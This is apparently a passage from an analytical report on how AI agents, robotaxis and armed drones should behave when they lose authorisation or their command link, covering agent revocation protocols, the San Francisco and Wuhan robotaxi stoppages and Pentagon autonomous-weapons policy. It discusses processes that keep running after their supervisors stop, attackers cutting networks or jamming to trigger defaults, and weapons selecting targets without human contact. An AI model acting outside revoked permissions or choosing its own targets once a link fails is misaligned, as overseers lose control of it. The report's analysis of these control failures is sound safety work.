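Zhu and Wang's own test suggests the same thing, though it was small and used no outside provider. In two runs they only cancelled the task, and in a third they only retired the permission at its source. In all three, an action that the agent had already scheduled went through. In two further runs they also had the service due to carry out the action refuse anything that relied on the retired permission. This fence at the receiving end blocked the late action both times, as it did in a run with a restart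 and another in which an outdated process tried to act. All 17 test scenarios gave the results they had specified in advance, which supports the logic but does not show how today's frameworks compare.

Like a fencing token, a fence works only if the receiving service checks it. But the order to set up the fence has to reach that service first, which may not happen during a partition. If it doesn't, Zhu and Wang's protocol reports the result as "indeterminate" and never treats a timeout as proof that the work has stopped. This is more accurate than reporting success, but somebody still has to decide what to do about the unreachable service.

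Metere had a similar problem on a single computer. An early version of the supervisor froze or killed an agent but not the physics simulation it had launched, because the simulation ran in a separate session. In one test of another early version, 15 simulation processes kept running after the supervisors meant to control them had stopped. The version that Metere reports on finds and signals every process an agent has started. Even so, in the test that froze all 16 agents, one request sent to the language model before the freeze still completed. That request was harmless, but freezing the agent would also not have recalled a payment order it had already sent.

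### What an attacker gains by cutting the network

He and Yu argue on security grounds for refusing actions when contact is lost. If the gateway kept relying on the last counter value, an attacker with old certificates could keep them valid by isolating the gateway. If a hijacked agent with a standing permission took 50 actions a second during an hour-long network outage, a gateway that kept relying on the last value would let through 180,000 actions, while one that stopped relying on it after five seconds would let through 250.

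But an attacker who only wants to stop the work needs no permission. He and Yu concede that any outage of their gateway blocks every agent's changes, and they call the gateway a single point of failure. It follows that the attacker can halt every agent that depends on the gateway by cutting its link to the revocation service for more than five seconds.

Spreading authority over several coordinators makes it harder to halt agents by withholding authorisation, but does not rule it out. In one of Metere's tests, two of the four coordinators refused all honest votes. They could not create a false lease, but all 16 processes of the running job froze. Refusing to vote leaves no proof of wrongdoing, so the system could not expel the two and had to wait for a human operator. Metere regards this as the safe way to fail. With two or three coordinators, any one can cause such a halt. A group of seven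 can lose two members and continue, and a group of ten can lose three, but the larger group helps little if all its members depend on the same cable.

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) calls halting "strictly preferable" to acting under an old or unverified policy in regulated, safety-critical settings. In its proposed architecture, an agent confirms its policy at a set interval, 60 seconds in healthcare, and halts if a network partition lasts longer. The architecture has not run on its intended hardware. Sharma gives the example of 5,000 clinical agents, each making 100 recommendations an hour. In 60 seconds, they could make about 8,300 recommendations under an outdated policy. If the partition then lasted the rest of the hour, halting would withhold about 490,000 recommendations.

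Sharma's preference is right if an outdated recommendation could be fatal and doctors can easily manage without the agents. It is much less convincing if the latest policy change concerned a single drug and the hospital has come to rely on the agents for all the others, because p is then small for most recommendations and S is large. If an attacker can cause partitions at will, S also matters more often than it would with accidental failures alone.

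Limiting what a halt stops makes it less disruptive. Metere's rules require a lease only for irreversible actions, but in practice the supervisor freezes the entire program when the lease runs out, so reversible work stops too. A program can avoid being frozen halfway through writing a file by requesting permission from the supervisor before each irreversible step. The strictest rule in He and Yu's scheme applies at high assurance levels, so a different default is possible where less is at stake. Their scheme also lets an authorised person sign an emergency override. The gateway has to verify the signature, so the override helps when the revocation service is unreachable but not when the gateway is down.

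Designers could also approve a few actions in advance that an agent may take during a partition, as some do for robots in emergencies. An agent that loses contact halfway through a data transfer might keep permission only to finish or undo that transfer. The permission would have to name the exact job and work only once, because an attacker could otherwise cut the network to activate it.

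## Robotaxis that stopped in traffic: San Francisco and Wuhan

Unlike a software agent that freezes when its permission lapses, a driverless taxi that stops in a traffic lane holds up everyone behind it. Large numbers of robotaxis did this twice within four months. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped and waited for advice from remote staff. On 31 March 2026, about 100 cars of Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped on main roads in Wuhan, China, for reasons that neither Baidu nor the authorities have explained.

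### Driving on, asking and stopping

The minimal risk condition is the stable state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. The term appears in SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. A level 3 system relies on a human operator, while a level 4 system, the kind that robotaxis use, has to keep driving safely or reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

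A car parked at the kerb is clearly in such a condition, but a car stopped in a busy lane might also qualify. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum to the definition. He says a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3. The label matters because level 3 assumes that a human can take over, which a robotaxi's passengers cannot do.

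The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the state distinguishes two kinds of remote worker. A remote driver controls the car in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal while the car keeps driving itself. A robotaxi that meets something unusual can therefore act on its own, or request help from a remote assistant and wait. If it cannot go on, it should pull over and park. California also requires manufacturers to describe how a driverless car comes to a controlled stop when a system failure prevents it from reaching a minimal risk condition.

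A robotaxi may pull over as a fallback or make a controlled stop in its lane. If it waits in the lane for a remote assistant's reply, it affects other traffic the same way a stop there does, although its software may treat the wait as part of the trip.

### San Francisco's dark signals

Fortune (2025) reported that the power cut affected 130,000 customers at one point. Waymo wrote in its 23 December statement, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that it affected nearly a third of the city. Signals went dark along major routes, police directed traffic by hand, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home.

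Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver halts and then goes in turn. By the company's count, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the cars occasionally sent requests for a remote worker to confirm their choice, and that day so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledges that late replies added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. It suspended the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Rides resumed on Sunday evening, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025).

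The Assembly's paper adds figures without giving their source. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, for a total of at least 53 hours. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself. The paper does not separate cars waiting for a reply from cars stuck in the general gridlock, so the 1,593 stops are not a count of delayed requests.

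The backlog of requests seems well established, since Waymo had no obvious reason to invent it. A loss of mobile coverage is much less certain. Smith suggested that the blackout might have cut the cars' wireless links, but he labelled this speculation. By Waymo's account, the requests reached its staff and its order to park reached the cars, which counts against a complete loss, though some cars may have been in streets with a weak signal. Smith also wondered whether the assistants had replied in time but the cars had rejected their suggestions as unsafe, a possibility Waymo does not mention.

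His remaining suggestion fits Waymo's account best. He had noticed that companies across the industry had inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests for help when their staff received more than they could handle. An overloaded help desk needs a different remedy from a failed link, because a second mobile network would not shorten the queue and extra staff cannot reach a car that has no signal.

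### Why a harmless check failed

Waymo's statement gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 300 robotaxis share ten remote assistants, and each reply takes half a minute, so the assistants can send 20 replies a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once per hour of driving, so the fleet sends about five requests a minute. Each car waits half a minute for its answer, which would barely delay the traffic behind it.

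In a blackout, each car reaches a signal and sends a request to the assistants after every five minutes of driving. If all 300 cars are moving, they send 60 requests a minute, but the assistants can handle only 20. Cars pile up at the signals until those still moving send only 20 requests a minute.

At that point the assistants release 20 cars a minute, so each of the 300 gets its turn once every 300/20 = 15 minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving and ten standing. In general, once the assistants are fully busy, the time a car stands at each check is

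N/m − T,

where N is the number of cars, m the number of replies a minute and T the minutes of driving between checks.

| Cars in service | Cars moving | Cars standing | Time standing at each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 9 | 0.5 minutes |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 300 | 100 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 600 | 100 | 500 | 25 minutes |

The first row assumes that requests arrive evenly. The assistants can keep only 100 cars moving, so above about 110 cars, each car the company adds in effect leaves one more standing at a junction. A trial with one car, or a small outage affecting 20, would show only half-minute pauses. Waymo did find its checks effective in smaller outages.

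Congestion makes the queue for assistance worse. If an assistant needs a minute to assess a crowded junction instead of half a minute, the 300 cars stand for 25 minutes at each check. Smith notes that some of the robotaxis pictured in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. A reply doesn't help the second car in a line until the first has received one, so assistants who answer requests strictly in order of arrival may spend part of their time on cars that cannot move.

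Doubling the number of assistants would cut the wait for the 300 cars to two and a half minutes. If the cars instead asked for help a third as often, the queue would disappear and the wait would return to half a minute with no extra staff. This would be cheaper, but the cars would have to decide correctly at more junctions by themselves.

As with an AI agent that waits for approval, asking is worthwhile only if the wait does less harm than a reply would be expected to prevent. In this example, each request also delays every car behind it in the queue by three seconds, which a car deciding on its own doesn't take into account. The company can see how long the queue is, so it could tell the cars when to stop asking, if it had already decided what they should do instead.

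### Wuhan's stopped cars

Wuhan had more than 1,000 fully driverless Apollo Go cars, the service's largest fleet in China, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. Traffic police began receiving emergency calls at about 9 p.m. on 31 March, EVMagz reported, and found cars stopped on city streets and elevated highways.

The police blamed a "system failure" and said that passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt. The figure of at least 100 cars in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* came from a traffic officer in a video published by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. The officer said that the doors opened but that some passengers did not want to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Local media reported that some passengers stayed in their cars for nearly two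 hours.

数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published 100 days after the stoppage, estimates that 80 to 100 cars stopped and reports that several drivers could not avoid them and hit them from behind. The police notice, as Reuters and others reported it, did not mention collisions. The two accounts are compatible if the collisions were minor, but the commentary gives no source for its information.

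Two passengers' accounts suggest that the help line was overloaded too. One told the Chinese outlet Red Star News that the car moved jerkily at first, turned a corner and stopped. The screen showed a message that the driving system had a fault and that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the SOS button, and an agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault, offered a refund and let the passenger leave. FintecDaily金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats this account. The other passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up each time. That passenger had to call the customer hotline more than 20 times to reach anybody, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

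### What might have stopped them

Nobody has published an official cause beyond the police's initial statement. On 2 April a Wuhan transport official promised that the investigation's findings would be made public. By late July neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). On 5 September FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not explained the cause or said what it had changed since.

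The network explanation therefore comes from customer-service staff and outside experts. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a problem with the cars' connection to Baidu's servers, or a software flaw, had triggered a "safe stop". The 数智研究社 commentary states as fact that the cars lost contact with the servers, but names no source.

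Some of the evidence does not fit well with a lost connection. The first passenger's SOS call went through within seconds, so that car could carry a voice call, though perhaps over a separate connection. The screen reported a fault in the driving system, which could describe many problems. If all of the roughly 1,000 cars had lost contact with their servers at once, we might expect far more than 100 to stop. But many cars may have been parked or out of service, and the police figure of 100 was a minimum.

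How to judge the cars' behaviour depends on why they stopped. A car that has lost only its remote link, and still has working cameras and computers, could in principle drive to the next exit or lay-by. If the driving software itself has failed, stopping at once may be the safest option left, even on an elevated road. If a faulty server sends every car a valid order to stop, the link is still working, so a rule for lost contact would not apply.

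Industry insiders told The Paper that the cars had probably behaved as intended. They thought an unexpected event had set off a safety self-check, which stopped the cars as a precaution. They compared this with San Francisco, where they said Waymo's cars had stopped under a similar rule. Waymo gave a different account, in which its cars were built to cross dark signals but were held up by the checks.

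A stop rule can work as designed in every car and still be a bad design for a fleet. TechNode reported that the mechanism in Wuhan may not have allowed for the effect of a large-scale failure on public traffic. Its designers may have measured the stopping rule's S for only one stopped car. The same error appears wherever many devices share a default, including solar inverters that disconnect together.

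Smith suspects the problem in San Francisco was that developers and their remote-assistance systems treat each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system. Clearing a jam may require freeing particular cars first, and a program that processes one car at a time cannot identify them. I give this explanation more weight than a fault in any single car, because the queue formed even though Waymo's cars could handle most dark signals.

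Philip Koopman, a computer-engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, held the people who plan and regulate these services responsible. In a news report carried by LexisNexis, he said regulators would be "derelict" if they did not respond to a mishandled blackout by demanding proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. Before the blackout, Smith and Matt Wansley had already called for developers and local officials to prepare together for lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and roads blocked by the cars.

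Waymo's statement supports the view that planning failed in San Francisco. The company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was only now adapting them to the size of its fleet. A power cut is easy to foresee in a city prone to earthquakes, and a company can estimate in advance how many requests one would produce. The original fault in Wuhan can't be judged in the same way until the findings are available, but the unanswered emergency calls were a failure of preparation whatever stopped the cars.

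### Waymo's software and California's rules

Waymo's main remedy was to make its cars request human help less often. It promised software that gives them information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Smart Cities Dive reported on 5 January 2026 that the update was on its way to the whole fleet, and by June the cars had received an update of this kind, according to the Assembly's paper. Waymo also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews.

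This change is probably right, since the example above shows how quickly the queue shrinks when cars request fewer human checks. But it means some crossings no longer get a human check, and Waymo has not said how often those checks caught a mistake. If cars learn of a power cut over a mobile network, the power cut might also block that message, though a car that can infer a regional outage from several dark signals in a row would not need it.

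California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved new rules on 28 April 2026. They were not simply a response to the blackout, because the DMV had published a first draft in August 2024 and a state law of that year already required several of the measures. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main ones:

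- Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can close an area to robotaxis, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message.
- Remote drivers and assistants must meet standards for licensing and training.
- The DMV can restrict the size of a company's fleet, or where and in what weather it operates, where previously it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

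The emergency-response provisions have been in force since 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Police can also issue a company a notice, which carries no set penalty, when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) dates this power from 1 July, while the Assembly's paper gives 1 January, before the DMV had finished the rules.

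The 30-second rule would have spared the dispatcher 53 minutes on hold, but it would not by itself get a car moving. Neither the DMV's summary nor the Assembly's paper mentions a limit on how long a car may wait for an assistant's reply, or a minimum number of assistants per car. The order to clear an area works only if the car has a signal to receive it and a passable road to leave by.

Companies must now report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time. The last item should reveal shared failures that would be missed by counting incidents individually. But the definition covers only a car that cannot continue and needs someone to retrieve or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that stands in a junction for ten minutes and then drives off on an assistant's advice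 seems to fall outside it. The Assembly's paper gives the blackout as an example of immobilization but also says that Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips, so many of the 1,593 long stops might not appear in the new reports.

### China's suspension and its new standard

China's response was more drastic. Apollo Go stopped taking passengers anywhere in Wuhan on 1 April. That month the authorities suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles nationwide, barred companies from expanding or starting new tests, and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

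The suspension has since eased. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the industry review ended in late June and that some cities had begun issuing permits again, The Straits Times reported on 23 July. Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen. In Wuhan, residents saw Apollo Go cars on the road from early July, some with safety drivers, and by 3 August customers could reportedly book rides in three districts. The restart was partial. FintecDaily found that people in one district completed trips, while others, in Caidian, waited a long time without getting a car. Keeping to suburban roads at first is sensible while the public does not know what went wrong, because it limits the harm if the cars stop together again.

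A mandatory national standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires a car to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, and sets out when and how the car must manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance. The 数智研究社 commentary describes a clause in the June draft that bears directly on Wuhan, requiring the car to find a reasonable course of action with its own equipment, and not leave the problem to a remote assistant, when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

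Shanghai also requires remote staff for test and demonstration vehicles. Its measures, in force since 30 October 2026, require one remote safety officer per car by default, or one for every three cars with approval, according to the guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The guide's compiler used language models to prepare it and warns readers to check the official texts. With one officer for every three cars, the 300 cars in the earlier example would have 100 people to help them instead of ten, and no queue would form. This would be expensive, because a service that needs one employee for every three cars saves much less on drivers.

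The Shanghai measures also require a company to send staff to an immobilized driverless car within 15 minutes. This is easy for one car, but if 100 cars stop at once, the company needs about 100 crews spread across the city, and they have to drive through the traffic jam the cars have caused. A car that can leave the road by itself needs no crew. On an elevated highway, however, that may mean driving some distance to the next exit without remote help, and the manufacturer would have to show that the car can do so safely.

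## Drones and weapons that lose their command link

In August 2025 the US Navy was testing unmanned boats off California when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed around the world. Two dozen boats lost contact with their operators and drifted, and the test stopped for almost an hour. Jeans (2026) reported this for Reuters in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, based on internal Navy documents.

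Engineers use the term "lost link" for a loss of connection between a vehicle and its remote operator. A robotaxi that loses its link can park, but a boat with its engine idle drifts with the wind and current, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. Some of these vehicles also carry weapons, so their designers need one default for movement and another for the use of force.

### What an hour adrift costs

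In a one-knot current, a boat drifts about 1.9 kilometres in an hour. In a test on an empty range with crewed boats nearby, this does no harm and mainly wastes staff time. If a shipping lane lies 1.5 kilometres away, the same drift would carry two dozen small, low boats into the path of cargo ships. A ship at 18 knots covers more than 500 metres a minute and cannot stop quickly, and nobody aboard the drifting boats can answer its radio call.

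In combat, a drifting boat is an easy target. Suppose the enemy has a 2% chance each minute of finding and sinking it. Its chance of surviving an hour is 0.98^60, or about 30%, so a force of 24 drifting boats would lose about 17. S (the loss from wrongly stopping) is small on a test range but close to the value of the whole force in a battle. A default that the Navy found tolerable off California may therefore be a bad one in combat.

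A boat could instead use its engine and satellite navigation to hold its position, or head for a refuge chosen beforehand. Jeans does not report whether the boats' software was programmed to stop them when the link was lost or had no instructions for that case.

Starlink had also caused problems in tests in April 2025, before the August outage. According to Jeans, a Navy safety report found that it struggled with the amount of data needed to control several boats and flying drones at once. A trial with one boat would not reveal this problem. For example, if a connection carries 40 megabits a second and each boat needs five, eight boats work well, but a ninth degrades the service for all of them. Connections were also intermittent in other tests in the weeks before the August outage, and the causes were not immediately clear.

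A second link can greatly reduce the time without contact. If each link is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down for about 53 minutes a year, compared with 88 hours for one link alone. But the safety report also found problems with two alternatives, Silvus radios and a Viasat network system. Most of the benefit is also lost if one cause, such as overload or jamming, affects both links.

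Bryan Clark, an autonomous-warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, told Jeans that the benefits of a cheap service available almost everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. That is a good reason to buy Starlink, but boats still need a useful default for when it fails. The provider may also cut the link on purpose. Jeans cites an earlier Reuters report that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops as they tried to retake territory. A company that supplies the only link can in effect halt the vehicles, much as an unreachable authorisation service can halt software agents.

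### Loiter, return, land or continue

Operators usually program an aircraft with one or more of four responses to a lost link.

| Default | What it assumes | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Loiter (circle or hover) | Contact will return before the fuel runs out, and nobody else needs the airspace | The outage is long |
| Return to a set point | The aircraft has enough fuel, knows its position and has a clear path | The wind has changed, or the ship it left has sailed on |
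| Land | The ground below is safe | The aircraft is over water, a road or a crowd |
| Continue the filed route | The plan still suits the conditions, and other traffic knows about it | A rescue helicopter has since entered the area |

Many breaks in contact last only seconds, so it makes sense to loiter first and return only if the link stays down. The time available for this depends on the trip home. Let B be the minutes of battery left, d the distance home, v the aircraft's speed through the air, w the headwind and r a reserve. The aircraft can loiter for at most

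B − d/(v − w) − r.

A drone loses its link 20 kilometres from home with 35 minutes of battery, including a five-minute reserve. At 60 kilometres an hour in still air, it needs 20 minutes to return, so it can wait ten. A headwind of 20 kilometres an hour lengthens the trip to 30 minutes, and the drone must turn back at once. A headwind of 30 kilometres an hour lengthens it to 40 minutes, and the drone cannot get home. A fixed setting such as "wait ten minutes, then return" is therefore unsafe unless the drone recalculates it in flight and has somewhere closer to land.

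Continuing the route is often the easiest choice for other traffic to deal with, even though it may look like the boldest. Crewed aircraft that lose radio contact in cloud similarly generally keep to their last cleared route, so that controllers can move others out of the way. A drone that turns for home may take a path only its operator knows. The operator can usually still telephone the controllers, but this helps only if everyone already knows what the drone will do.

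Predictability becomes more important as drones become common. In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule that would routinely allow drone flights beyond the operator's sight, which have needed individual approval. Suppose 30 delivery drones lose their shared mobile network and all return to a depot where one can land each minute. If they arrive at about the same time with ten minutes of battery left, about ten land there and the other 20 come down somewhere else. To prevent this, the operator has to plan different landing sites or staggered returns in advance.

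### How jamming turns a default into a weakness

The loiter calculation assumes that outages are accidental, but an enemy with a jammer, a transmitter that drowns out the control signal, can decide when an outage begins and how long it lasts. An enemy who also knows the aircraft's default can trigger it by jamming, which gives them crude control over the aircraft. If the default is to return home, the enemy can send the drone back at any time, and anyone who follows it may find the launch site. A drone that loiters runs down its battery, and one that lands may be captured.

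Continuing the route works better against jamming if the aircraft can navigate. Signals from navigation satellites are very weak when they arrive, so a jammer may block them too. The aircraft must then estimate its position from its own motion sensors. If the error grows by 2% of the distance flown, the estimate is off by 400 metres after 20 kilometres, which is accurate enough to find a valley but not a landing pad. A more sophisticated enemy can also spoof the aircraft by sending false navigation signals, so that it flies somewhere else when it tries to return home. Matching camera images to a stored map helps over distinctive ground, but much less over the sea.

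Reconnecting is also risky. The aircraft must be able to verify that the new signal comes from its own side, or an enemy could jam the operator and then take over. It must also reject outdated orders. The network may delay an attack order, and the operator may change the plan during the outage. A fencing token cannot stop the old order if it arrives before the new one, so an order to use force should also carry an expiry time.

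### The rule on weapons in 2012

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so it does not cover what an unarmed boat should do when adrift. The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected.

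The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications failed or degraded, the weapon would not by itself select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The weapon could still carry out its last order against a target already chosen.

The 2012 directive made exceptions to this rule. It allowed autonomous weapons under human supervision to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that were urgent or too numerous to handle otherwise, as long as the weapons did not select people as targets. Weapons outside the permitted categories could go ahead if three senior officials approved them before formal development and again before fielding. A designer who wanted a drone to choose new targets after losing contact could therefore still ask those officials for permission.

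A target selection can also become wrong with time. If an operator selects a column of trucks at noon and the link then fails, the crews may have surrendered by half past twelve, or refugees may have joined the column. The lost-link clause did not say how long a selection stayed valid. A separate provision said that weapons should complete attacks within a timeframe consistent with the operator's intentions, or else break off or request more input. A weapon with no link cannot request input, so it has to break off if it cannot complete the attack in time. This time limit resembles a lease, although the directive left its length to commanders and designers.

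### What replaced the clause in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version, omits the lost-link clause, but other provisions preserve much of its effect. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. A drone that takes orders while the link works but chooses its own targets when the link fails has such a mode, so it needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

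The 2023 directive also narrows what counts as an already selected target. It defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a general class or a particular model of tank. An operator therefore cannot select "every tank of this model" before launch and then describe whatever the drone finds during an outage as already selected. The provision on breaking off attacks now covers geographic area as well as time.

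Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibited no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). In the commentary *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, however, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, describes the revision as the first major update since then. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new version for having shortcomings similar to those of the old one.

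On lost links, Horowitz's description seems mostly right, because in both versions a designer needs senior approval for a weapon meant to choose new targets by itself. But under the old clause, testers could simply cut the link and check whether the weapon selected a new target. The 2023 categories depend on how the designers intend the weapon to work. If a software fault makes a semi-autonomous drone choose a new target when its link fails, the designers did not intend it to act autonomously, so the case falls under the general duties to test weapons and minimise failures. The directive lists degraded communications and jamming as causes of failure, but a specific rule would be harder to overlook.

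The Pentagon also added a sentence to the definition of failure. It defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's goals. This "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets", so the Pentagon did not want officials to treat S as zero.

The 2023 version also exempts from senior review autonomous weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles and vessels under an operator's supervision. These weapons may target only materiel (equipment, not people). The operator must be able to intervene and end an attack, which is impossible without a working link. Suppose an unmanned boat carrying such a weapon loses its link and drifts, and a fishing boat comes to help. The weapon might classify the fishing boat as an attacking vessel despite the people aboard, and nobody ashore could call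 off the attack. The exemption has no separate rule for lost links, but the safest reading is that it covers the weapon only while supervision is possible.

Under both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The 2012 version explicitly excluded the legal review from that power. The 2023 waiver paragraph does not repeat the exclusion, though another part of the directive separately requires legal reviews.

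### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The latest known update is still from January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service (2026) report from March, before the order.

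A new version of the directive could exist without being public. The military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported. Congress should still find out about a new directive, because a 2023 law requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

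Two of the memorandum's goals conflict when a link fails, though it does not mention lost links. It calls for AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action, and robust, meaning that they maintain their performance in varied circumstances, even outside their intended operating conditions. A jammed drone that keeps attacking is more robust but less controllable than one that stops. The memorandum also calls for contracts or other measures to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that the military depends on. If the Pentagon applied this requirement to communications, it would be hard to justify a boat that drifts whenever Starlink fails.

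According to Bloomberg News, the revised doctrine foresees systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If that remains true, a weapon with no command link should not be attacking new targets.

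The meaning of "select" is disputed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should also treat the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets as a weapon system, even when a separate drone carries out the attack. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors a narrower update of the existing definitions. The dispute matters for lost links because a rule that protects everything an operator has not selected is weak if the operator merely accepted a program's long list of targets before the link failed.

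A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the bill would turn some of the directive's testing protocols into law but did not spell out what human judgement would look like. The Pentagon would therefore probably still decide what a jammed weapon may do.

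### Disarmed by a jammer, or provoked by one

The argument for letting weapons choose new targets after losing contact is that a cheap jammer could otherwise neutralise an expensive force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) explains that supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to work where communications are degraded or blocked. A ban also gives an enemy more reason to invest in jamming. If a jammer cuts off 80 of 100 drones, it prevents 80 attacks under a ban, but only 40 if half the jammed drones can still attack successfully.

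Under a ban on new targets, drones that lose their link can still attack bridges, depots and anything else an operator chose beforehand. The ban most restricts attacks on vehicles that move or appear later, which are also the targets most likely to have changed or to be misidentified.

Under the earlier stopping rule, whether a drone that has lost its link should attack depends heavily on the battle. Suppose a mistaken attack does 50 times as much harm as a missed one. The drone should then hold fire when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If it made mistakes 1% of the time in trials, it may attack. But an enemy who is jamming the link may also be using decoys, and if these raise the error rate to 5%, the drone should hold fire. If jamming disarms every drone at once and the battle is lost, however, each missed attack may do 20 times as much harm as before. The threshold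 then rises to 20/70, or about 29%, and the drone should attack even with a 5% error rate.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the important one, the error rate against an enemy who is trying to cause mistakes. The drone also cannot determine during an outage whether the battle is at stake, so a commander would have to set the permission before launch.

Removing the ban would give the enemy a different reason to jam drones. In a letter to the defense secretary on 12 June 2026, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) warned that hurried changes to the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego was particularly concerned that adversaries might deliberately trigger such incidents, because a host country could respond by restricting American access to its bases or airspace. If a drone chooses its own targets whenever it loses contact, an enemy may be able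 to cause such an incident just by jamming it near an allied town.

A ban on new targets after the link is lost seems the better general default, with exceptions that a commander approves beforehand for a limited time and area. Stopping an attack usually loses only an opportunity, while a mistaken attack cannot be undone. The chance of a mistake may be low enough to justify an exception in a small patch of open sea that holds only warships, but an exception is much harder to justify on a road that civilians use.

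Movement needs a different default, because a vehicle that does nothing may still cause harm. For an armed boat, the two could work together like this:

| Situation | Movement | Force |
|---|---|---|
| The link drops for a few seconds | Keep the planned course and avoid other vessels | Attack only targets already selected |
| The outage continues | Leave shipping lanes and make for a preset refuge | Let earlier selections expire |
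| Satellite navigation fails too | Slow down and steer by onboard sensors | Hold fire, because the boat cannot confirm that it is inside its permitted area |
| The link returns | Verify the sender before changing course | Require fresh approval for each target |

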